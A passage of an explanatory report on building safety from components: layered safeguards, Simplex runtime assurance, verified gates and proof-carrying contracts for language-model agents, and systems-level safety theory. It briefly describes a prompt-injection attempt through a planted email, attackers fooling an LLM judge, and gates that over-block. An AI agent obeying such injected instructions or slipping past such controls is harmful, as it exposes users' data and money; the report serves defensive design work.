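| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 60,000 |

Updates also require fewer tests. A developer who replaces one of the two safeguards in the second row can run 300 new tests instead of 30,000.

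The last rows also show a weakness in the argument. Layering saves the most testing when the target is so strict that testing the whole stack is impractical, so nobody can check directly whether multiplying the rates was justified. The 3/n rule also assumes that test cases resemble the cases the system will meet. Attackers can break that assumption because they keep searching until they find a case that works, rather than picking cases at random.

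### Separate sensing systems in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars need extremely low failure rates, and their developers have worked out the layering argument in detail. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Without further assumptions, showing that a system meets this target would take more than a billion hours of recordings, or a year of driving by at least 3.3 million cars.

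One proposed design for a self-driving car uses three sensing subsystems, each based on a different technology and engineered separately. The car treats a situation as safe if at least two of the three do. The combined system can make a dangerous mistake in two ways. It can miss a real danger, or it can detect a "ghost", a danger that isn't there, and brake hard with another car close behind.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not assume full independence. They assume that for any two subsystems, the probability that both make the same kind of mistake is at most c times the product of their separate probabilities:

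P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

Independence corresponds to c = 1. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, both subsystems in any given pair miss it with probability at most cp². The combined system misses a danger only if both subsystems in at least one of the three pairs miss it, so the probability of a miss is at most 3cp². The same bound applies to ghosts, so the probability of either mistake is at most 6cp².

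With c = 1, the target of one in a billion requires p to be about 1.3 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, each subsystem then needs about 230,000 hours without a failure, compared with 3 billion for the combined system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as needing on the order of 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹. Some dependence is tolerable because the required hours grow only with the square root of c. At c = 10, each subsystem needs about 735,000 hours.

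Even c = 10 is a demanding assumption, though. It requires the radar subsystem to miss at most about one in 25,000 of the dangers that the camera subsystem misses. For subsystems this reliable, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures would correspond to a c of more than 10,000. The separate tests provide almost no evidence about this, because a recording in which the camera subsystem makes no mistakes cannot show how the radar subsystem behaves when the camera subsystem fails.

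The case for independence therefore depends on physical differences between the sensors. Radar works in bad weather but can misread irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. In fog and heavy rain, a camera may miss an object, while lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may detect a ghost in the reflections from airborne particles. Because the bound counts misses and ghosts separately, the shared cause is less of a problem. This reasoning is persuasive for weather, but less so for an unusual object that the software behind every sensor has never encountered.

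Mobileye, the driving-technology company that Shashua leads, built its products around this argument. In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua estimates that human drivers have an accident with injuries about once every 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis that were ten times safer, each driving five hours a day, would still have one every day. Shashua therefore aims for a thousandfold improvement, or one accident every 50 million hours.

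Mobileye developed one subsystem that can drive with cameras alone and another that can drive with radar and lidar alone. If their failures are independent, each can fail about once in 7,000 hours and both will fail together only about once in 50 million hours (7,000 squared). By the 3/n rule, showing that a subsystem meets this rate takes about 21,000 hours without a failure, compared with 150 million for the combined system. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* gives similar figures: tens of thousands of hours for a separate subsystem, and hundreds of millions after every update for a system that merges sensor data early.

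Mobileye states in its safety methodology that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of each subsystem's probability of missing it. In an editorial, Shashua supports this multiplication by comparing the subsystems to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. That is plausible for software bugs, but both phones may fail if the pocket gets wet. The editorial does not report how often the two subsystems failed together.

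More recently, Mobileye no longer treats a low average failure rate as enough. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also requires eliminating unreasonable risks, however rarely they cause an accident. Shashua's example was a baby lying on the road, as Driving Vision News reported in *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. Engineers can reproduce that situation on a test track, so Mobileye handles it through a separate safety process. It relies on redundancy for rare errors that nobody can predict.

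### A million steps without an error

Developers can also get several layers from one model by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to get a small language model through more than a million dependent steps. Their system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right makes its first mistake after about a hundred moves on average.

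MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. It makes a fresh call to the model, giving it the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. It discards the answer and asks again if the answer is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's error rate rose to about 10% in answers longer than roughly 700 tokens.
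3. It counts identical answers as votes and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. The winning position goes into the next call.

To see how much voting helps, suppose that only two answers compete, and that each vote is independent and right with probability p. A sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains w wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k)(1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w(1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image like this, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. As a probability:

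P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1, and each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by 99. Raising the success rate of one step to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run:

| Required lead k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
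| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising k from 3 to 4 increases the average number of votes per step only from about 3.1 to 4.1. Small steps are essential, however, because long answers rarely match. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, at p = 0.99, asking for 100 moves per call would nearly triple the cost, and asking for 1,000 would multiply it by more than 10,000.

Meyerson and colleagues first tested the model, gpt-4.1-mini, on 10,000 randomly chosen steps. It never got the same step wrong in both of two separate runs. They calculated that a lead of three would be enough for a 95% chance of success. The full run then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, as the tests of single steps had predicted.

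By the 3/n rule, the run's million correct steps show that voting fails less than about three times in a million. This doesn't fully confirm the formula, which predicts one failure in a billion when the single-vote error rate is one in 1,000.

The votes were not completely independent either. If every step had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the number, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

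Hard steps matter because voting makes the model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, even when that answer is wrong. If the model gets one step right only 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes lowers its chance of being right to 23%. A single step like that would ruin most runs, yet it would barely change the average error rate across a million steps.

Several features of the task made the result possible. The prompt supplied a strategy that works, so the model only had to carry it out. The steps were small and similar, and a short description of the disks contained all the information needed for the next call. Each step had one correct answer, and software could compare answers exactly. The correct answers were also known in advance, so Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate before the full run. They acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code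 can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether a model can follow a plan for a very long time.

Voting suits some office work. An accounts agent could vote on the total printed on an invoice, but it would gain less from voting on whether an unusual invoice is genuine, because a convincing forgery could mislead the model the same way every time. Free-text answers would also require another component, perhaps a second model, to decide which answers count as the same.

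### How much shared failure the view can tolerate

All of these calculations depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* that a majority vote becomes exponentially more reliable as agents are added, if the agents are better than chance and err independently. Their own theory of more complex networks leaves out correlated failures and confident wrong answers.

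The joint miss rate of two safeguards is p₁ × s, where p₁ is the first safeguard's miss rate and s is the share of its misses that the second also misses. If the safeguards are independent, s equals p₂, the second safeguard's overall miss rate. If both safeguards miss 1% of harmful cases and s is 50%, the joint rate is 0.5%, fifty times the product of their separate miss rates. The second safeguard still halves the number of harmful cases that get through, but the reduction in testing depends on s being close to p₂, and separate tests measure p₂ but not s.

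Adding more layers does not remove a shared weakness. Suppose 1% of harmful requests are in a language that none of the safeguards can handle. Together, the safeguards will then miss at least 1% of harmful requests, no matter how many there are. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded, by argument rather than measurement, that the techniques share many of them. The strongest claims about layering hold only if such shared failures are very rare among the cases the system meets, including those an attacker has already used successfully against the first safeguard.

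## The view that one small verified component should limit the rest

When control engineers cannot fully analyse a machine, they often add a single component that can overrule the machine's complex controller and is simple enough to verify completely. They do this instead of stacking safeguards that may share a weakness.

In May 2016 a small verified component saved a student F-16 pilot who had passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The component, an automatic system, calculated that the aircraft was about to crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the rescue to introduce runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system in operation and giving control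 to a trusted fallback when a safety limit is near. The main controller can be a person, an ordinary program or a neural network. The safety proof gets no harder as that controller becomes more complex, and it remains valid if the controller is replaced.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and has three components:

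- A high-performance controller does the work. Nobody has verified it.
- A fallback controller is simpler, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from a known set of starting states.
- A decision component checks the system at regular intervals and switches to the fallback before the system can leave that set.

At each check, the decision component computes which states the system could reach before the next check, whatever the high-performance controller does. If the fallback could recover from all of them, the high-performance controller keeps control. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and it may hand back control once the danger has passed.

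Checking whether the system is already breaking a safety rule would be too late, because machines have momentum. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can't be stopped from hitting it. A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting there, can keep the system within its safety limits forever, so the set of recoverable states depends on the fallback. The largest set that any controller could achieve within the machine's physical limits is called the viability kernel.

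Suppose the fallback for a car approaching a wall is to brake hard. If the car travels at speed v and its brakes slow it at a rate b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Its state is recoverable if its distance d from the wall satisfies:

d ≥ v²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. The decision component has to switch earlier than that, because the car may speed up between checks. Suppose the checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the engine can add at most 3 metres per second every second. By the next check, the car could have travelled 2.0 metres and reached 20.3 metres per second. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the decision component must switch if the wall is less than 43.2 metres away.

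With this rule, the car never hits the wall, however bad the high-performance controller is. If the car is in a recoverable state at one check, either it will still be in one at the next check or the fallback is already braking from a recoverable state.

The proof is only as reliable as its model of the car. On a wet road that halves the braking force, a car that starts braking 43.2 metres from the wall will hit it at about 13.6 metres per second. Engineers can assume the worst road in the model, but then the decision component has to switch to the fallback 84.4 metres from the wall. On dry roads, the fallback will often interrupt a controller that was doing nothing dangerous.

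### Checking the fallback during operation

Proving in advance that a fallback works is difficult for systems with complicated dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced the advance proof with checks during operation. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
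2. The fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with that one and ends in a state where the system can safely remain.
3. The decision component calculates what the sequence would do, allowing for disturbances. If the system would stay safe forever, this sequence replaces the one in storage.
4. The system carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

For the car, a sequence might be accelerating for 0.1 seconds and then braking to a stop. If a check fails or takes too long, the car continues with the last sequence that passed. The system starts with a safe sequence, and only another safe sequence can replace it, so the system stays safe even if both controllers are wrong. The trusted part is now the decision component and its model of the system.

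Mehmood and colleagues simulated 15 F-16s crossing a circle under the control of neural networks. When the networks flew the aircraft directly, two collided. With the decision component, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. A decision component that rejected every new sequence would also be safe but not useful, so they also proved that if the high-performance controller always leaves a way to recover, and the other two components always find and accept it, the high-performance controller keeps control throughout.

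### Several controllers, and neural networks

Systems with several controllers need contracts as well as fallbacks. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a rover with a planner that chooses destinations and a navigator that steers. When the battery runs low, the planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last charging station. This works only if the navigator can get the rover there on the remaining charge.

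The contract for the navigator's fallback controller guarantees that the return trip uses no more energy than the rover has spent since leaving the station. The high-performance controller has no such guarantee. If the rover left with 100 units of energy, the planner must turn it back before it has used 50, with a small margin for the time between checks. The planner and navigator must switch to their fallbacks together. If they switched independently, the planner could send the rover home while the navigator took a route that drained the battery.

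More recent work applies the architecture to deep learning. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run neural networks in one virtual machine and put the fallback, the monitor and the connections to sensors and motors in another. The software that separates the two machines is designed to stop a crash or cyberattack in the first from reaching the second. The fallback also takes over if a network responds too late. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a rover, and warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

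*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) covers systems that choose among several candidate controllers. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose Simplex as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models.

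### When one of two channels may be perfect

Even a simple component may contain a mistake. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculated how much protection a component gives if it is probably, but not certainly, free of faults. The problem arose at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was faultless, so it was allowed to fail at most once in a thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have no design faults at all.

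Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The reactor fails to shut down only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
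3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect, and this is the same for every demand. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

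P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails once in a thousand demands and B has a 99% chance of being perfect, the system's failure probability is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels can underestimate how often both fail together, because some demands are harder than others. If A fails, the demand is probably hard, so B is more likely to fail too. The Littlewood–Rushby bound avoids this problem because step 3 allows B to fail on exactly the same demands as A. The multiplication only requires A's failure on one demand to be independent of a fixed property of B's design. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares this to drawing one ball from an urn of possible demands and another from an urn of programs that B's developers might have written.

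In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and a discovery about one channel can change an assessor's opinion of the other. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some shared fault defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the bound in the example to one in 50,000. Improving either channel cannot bring the bound below C. A later result by Littlewood and Povyakalo avoids assumptions about how the assessor's opinions are related. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident of the same for p_B, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less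 than once in 100 million demands.

Suppose the accounts agent's LLM judge misses 10% of attempts to pay more than $500,000, and there is a 1% chance that the gate enforcing the limit has a bug. The bound on the probability that a given attempt succeeds is then 0.1%. This figure averages over whether the gate has a bug. No attempt will succeed if the gate is correct, but as many as 10% may succeed at every company that uses the gate if it has a bug. An attacker who can always fool the judge raises p_A to 1, which raises the bound to 1%.

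No amount of testing can show that B is perfect, because a channel that almost never fails passes the same tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore require only that B's failure rate be below a tiny value ε. If p_B is now the probability that B's failure rate exceeds ε, the bound becomes ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B. With ε at 1 in a million, the bound in the reactor example, without C, rises only from 10 to about 11 in a million. With ε at 1 in 10,000, it rises to about 109 in a million, so this weaker requirement is useful only if B is far more reliable than A.

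### Gates for language-model agents

For a language-model agent, the high-performance controller is the model, and the small component is a check that every tool call must pass. Nowaczyk recommends giving each tool a fixed input format, rejecting any call that doesn't match it, and limiting what each tool can do. If the agent's one payment tool can pay only approved suppliers, the model can't send money to anyone else, even when its reasoning is wrong.

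*Soteria* (2026) checks whole plans as well as individual tool calls. A language model writes a plan, and a verifier compares it with formal rules before the agent uses any tool. A monitor then blocks any step that would break the rules, and the plan includes steps for recovering. In tests with several models, no agent broke a rule, and agents completed 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points more tasks than with the best alternative. This is good evidence that strict limits need not make an agent less useful.

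Long plans are harder to verify. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey published three months before *Soteria*, reports that verifiers could check plans of 5 to 30 actions in restricted settings, but not the plans of 50 to 500 or more actions that are common in software engineering.

### Making the agent prove that each action is safe

A fixed gate must decide for itself whether to allow an action, so its rules have to be simple. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the harder work to the agent, which must supply a mathematical proof with every tool call. A contract in this system is an agreement between two parties, written as formal constraints. The parties also provide a model of each tool that describes everything it might do. The agent runs in a sandbox and can act only through a program called the Airlock. Each action takes four steps:

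1. The Airlock gives the agent a view of the current state, which can leave out private data.
2. The agent chooses a tool call and writes a proof that the call respects the contract.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to establish, and a small program checks the proof.
4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the call. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message.

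The agent must prove that the call is safe in every state that satisfies the contract and is consistent with what the agent can see. For each such state, the tool's model must allow at least one result, and every result it allows and every intermediate state during the call must satisfy the contract. The full version of this requirement also covers changes that may occur while the agent is writing its proof.

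In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip for at most €2,000. The hotel must have a rating of at least 7, and the passport may go only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel's rating is 5, so no valid proof exists. It then reads a planted email and tries to send the passport to the attacker's address, which also fails because no valid proof exists. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the attack. After a €900 booking, proving that another one fits the budget takes only simple arithmetic.

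Between calls, the Airlock runs a control step that serves the same purpose as the Simplex fallback. If waiting any longer could break the contract, the step corrects the problem or ends the contract by an agreed procedure, such as a refund.

The main theorem states that the constraints hold at every moment while the contract is running, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. Like the argument for the braking car, the proof is by induction. It relies on four assumptions:

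- The proof checker accepts only correct proofs.
- The tool models include everything that can actually happen.
- The contract starts in a permitted state, and the control step preserves it.
- The Airlock runs as designed.

The guarantee about the Airlock's records extends to the real world only if the records are accurate and the constraints are sufficient for the protection the parties want. The agent must also have no way to act except through the Airlock, because otherwise these assumptions would depend on how it behaves. If it could send email directly, for example, it could leak the family's documents without submitting a proof.

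The safety argument does not depend on what the agent computes or intends, so a company can install a new model without redoing it. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorems, but the method's practical value is still unmeasured. An agent that cannot find a proof in time cannot act, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* leaves open how often that would happen and what resources the proofs would require.

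### Enforcing the wrong rule

Perfect enforcement helps little if the rule is wrong. For example, a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could satisfy every clause by booking a useless trip.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a more dangerous example from aviation. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever it rated healthier. The computer it chose had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The mistake was in the requirements for judging a computer's health, so proving that the software met them would not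 have helped.

Littlewood and Rushby propose verifying a monitor against the safety goals of the whole aircraft, such as a minimum amount of fuel in each tank, instead of the detailed requirements for each component. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests that AI assistants could draft contracts and search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but nobody wants, like the trip with mismatched dates. *Soteria* already uses language models to help turn rules into formal specifications, but people still have to check the results. Unlike a verified gate, these methods can reveal missing rules before an accident does.

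### Relying on a learned component for the facts

A car with a verified braking controller will still hit a pedestrian if its neural network fails to detect them. *Perception Simplex* (2022) addresses this by adding a simpler obstacle detector that engineers can verify by mathematical analysis. The detector cannot replace the neural network, but it can check whether the network has missed an obstacle. If the mistake could cause a collision, a safety layer abandons the journey and acts to prevent the collision. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) develops this approach by having the learned and verifiable parts cooperate instead of only switching between them.

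Zheng and colleagues also want learned components to report "unknown" when they are too uncertain or when conditions differ from those they were designed for. This report can trigger the fallback, but a network that is confidently wrong won't produce it. If both channels of a system depend on the same learned component, its errors contribute to C in the Littlewood–Rushby bound, and verifying the rest of the system does not reduce those errors.

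Software agents often avoid this problem because a gate can read an amount or an account number directly from a record, but judgements are harder to check. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* lets the parties agree to accept the verdict of an appointed "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt. The agent can't keep asking until it gets a better answer, but a hotel can still write its description to win a high rating. The contract guarantees that the hotel has a rating of at least 7, not that the family will like it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that change cloud infrastructure. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but whether a change is right remains a probabilistic judgement.

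### When stopping is not safe

Every version of Simplex needs a safe state to return to. A car can pull over, a drone can land, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. Many language tasks have no such state. If someone asks a chatbot about chest pain, a wrong answer could be dangerous, but so could a refusal that delays treatment. The chatbot also cannot take back harmful advice once the user has read it. A gate would have to check the answer before sending it, which again requires a specification of "harmless".

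Agents that use tools are easier to stop safely, because blocking a payment, for example, usually leaves the money where it was. Interrupting a task can still cause damage if, say, an agent has deleted a company's old records but not yet saved the new ones. A gate could follow the same approach as the braking rule and allow the deletion only while a working backup exists. Builders would need to define recoverable states like this for each kind of task. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, found little integration of formal verification with runtime monitoring in any of the four fields they surveyed, which included power systems and autonomous vehicles.

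Delaying some actions, such as paying for urgent medical supplies or warning of a gas leak, can cause harm. A gate that blocks everything it cannot prove safe may therefore cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

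## The view that safety can be judged only for the whole system

Engineers who favour contracts, layers or verified gates try to support a claim about a system with evidence about its components. Others distrust any such claim, because a system can cause an accident even when every component meets its specification. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software safety since the early 1980s, gives the best-known version of this argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She concludes that safety is "a system property, not a component property".

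### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

On 3 December 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander began its descent towards the planet's south polar region, and nobody heard from it again. It sent no data on the way down, so the cause is not certain. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, gives the most probable sequence:

1. The lander's three legs unfolded while it was still hanging from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and the unfolding made at least one sensor give a brief false signal.
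2. The software accepted a signal as genuine if it lasted for two consecutive readings. It accepted the false one and stored it.
3. At a height of 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals. It used the stored signal and shut off the engines.
4. The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second. It hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

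Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. In engineering, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined in its requirements. Engineers knew that the sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, so the sensors had not failed. The software was required to shut off the engines after a touchdown signal, and it did. More reliable software built to the same requirements would still have crashed the lander.

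JPL's account fits this description less well. The board wrote that the software was supposed to ignore early signals and that this function "was not properly implemented". Leveson explains in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* how both accounts can be right. The requirements for the whole spacecraft, which MIT lecture slides reproduce, barred using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. The requirements given to the programmers did not mention the false signals, so the software met its own requirements but violated one that applied to the spacecraft.

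JPL had also come close to catching the mistake. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. The contractor then described how it had designed and tested the software. This evidence about a component was inadequate, but the experts had no further concerns.

### Reliable but unsafe

Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while leaking poison into a river. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable, but may prevent an accident if the procedure is wrong for the situation.

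A component's good record in one system can also mislead engineers who reuse it in another. The Ariane 5 rocket first flew in 1996, with guidance software from Ariane 4. It gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number that recorded this speed became too large for the space the software reserved for it. The main guidance computer and its backup both shut down, as designed after an error, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Leveson argues that years of safe use in one system provide no information about whether software is safe in a different one. That is too strong if the two systems are nearly identical, but Ariane 4's record included no flights that gained horizontal speed as quickly as Ariane 5 did.

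People's decisions can interact in the same way. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew had filled tanks at the front to lower the bow, because the dock did not fit the ship. An officer had left the car deck without waiting for the doors to close, to keep to the schedule, and the captain had no indicator that the doors were open. The car deck had no dividers to contain the water. Different groups had made the decisions about the ship, the harbour and the timetable. Leveson argues that each group decided reasonably given the information it had, but did not know how its choices affected the others'.

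Leveson also warns that extra safeguards create new interactions. NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could compensate for the other's errors. All the software problems in flight testing came from the system that managed the two versions. Calculations of joint miss rates leave out this kind of failure.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson told the trade magazine Control that industry should treat safety as a problem of control instead of failure. Her method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), begins with safety constraints, which are conditions the system must maintain. One constraint for the lander was that its engines must keep running until it reached the ground. Engineers then draw the control structure, which shows who or what enforces each constraint, what commands they can give and what feedback they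 receive. This structure can include managers and regulators as well as software. Each controller also has a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. The lander crashed because its software had a wrong process model and registered a landing while the lander was still in the air.

Engineers can apply these ideas before an accident through a procedure called STPA, which has two main steps. They first ask when each command would be dangerous. Shutting off the lander's engines was dangerous before touchdown, but it was also dangerous more than 50 milliseconds afterwards, because the lander could tip over. They then ask how the controller could come to give the command at the wrong time. For the lander, they would ask what could make a leg sensor signal a touchdown in mid-air.

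The same questions apply to the agent that pays bills. Suppose the company requires the agent to pay each invoice only once. The payment service completes a payment, but its confirmation arrives after the agent has stopped waiting. The agent has instructions to retry any unconfirmed payment, so it pays again. Both the agent and the payment service have followed their specifications. An engineer using STPA would ask how the agent could treat a paid invoice as unpaid, and might give each invoice a unique number so that the service can refuse a second payment.

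Accidents like the lander's show that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe. They are weaker evidence that STPA would have prevented the losses, because a dangerous interaction is much easier to recognise after an accident. Before the lander was lost, JPL's experts had asked nearly the right question about the touchdown signal but accepted a wrong answer.

### A theorem about safe agents that are unsafe together

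Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns part of the argument into a theorem, which states that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. Spera describes an agent by its capabilities and a system by rules of the form "whoever has all of these capabilities can also obtain that one". The closure of a set of capabilities is everything that someone who starts with that set can eventually obtain by applying the rules. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

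One example is enough to prove it. In the accounts department, let u₁ be the ability to change a supplier's bank details, u₂ the ability to pay listed suppliers, and f the forbidden ability to send the company's money to any account. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. One agent has u₁ and another has u₂:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Neither agent can reach f alone, because each lacks a capability that the rule requires. Together they can reach it, so the union of the two sets is unsafe even though each set is safe.

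The theorem depends on rules that need two or more capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, a forbidden capability would follow from a single starting capability through a chain of rules. Some agent would have that starting capability and could reach the forbidden one alone, so it would already have failed its own safety check.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions combine into dangerous ones, and companies give the two powers in the example to different employees so that theft requires two people to conspire. Splitting the powers between two agents that act on each other's messages may not provide this protection, because an attacker who deceives one agent may be able to use both.

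### Computing what a group of agents can reach

Engineers can also use the closure to find these combinations. An algorithm starts with the available capabilities and sets a counter for each rule to the number of capabilities that rule needs. It then processes the capabilities one at a time, subtracting one from the counter of every rule that needs the current capability. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds that rule's result to the available capabilities. It stops when it has processed them all. It processes each capability only once, so even a long list of rules takes little time.

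Spera illustrates this with an agent that books a trip to Paris. The agent starts with the abilities to interpret the request and to read the user's profile. Interpreting the request lets it search for flights, hotels and visa rules. The profile, flights and hotels together let it find the best price. It can then book the hotel and, because it has also checked the visa rules, the flight. In the last two rounds it adds the itinerary, insurance, local activities and finally a discounted package that requires both bookings and the insurance. After five rounds it has all 12 capabilities in the example.

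To check a team of agents, engineers can compute the closure of everything the team can do together and look for forbidden results. They can also look for minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one capability is removed. A team is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include one of these sets. In the accounts example, {u₁, u₂} is the only such set that does not contain f, so the company can remove the danger by withholding either u₁ or u₂.

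Spera then measured how common joint dependencies are in 900 records of tasks that require several tools. They appeared in 42.6% of the records overall, including 47.4% of those from one benchmark, ToolBench, and 36.5% of those from another, TaskBench. Spera used TaskBench's own labels. For ToolBench, Spera inferred the dependencies with an automatic rule, and two people who labelled a sample of 50 records mostly agreed with each other. Their agreement does not measure how often the rule was right, which Spera left to a follow-up on two more benchmarks.

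Most of the joint dependencies behind the 42.6% figure are probably harmless, such as needing both flight and hotel prices to plan a trip, so the figure does not measure how often combinations are dangerous. It does show that the theorem's main condition is common in ordinary tool use, so engineers cannot dismiss the three-capability example as a curiosity. Nobody has yet measured how often such combinations lead to something forbidden.

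### The same agents in a different order

Agents can also affect each other through their outputs. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that a system's safety depends mainly on its interaction topology, meaning which agents receive which others' output, in what order, and how the system combines their decisions.

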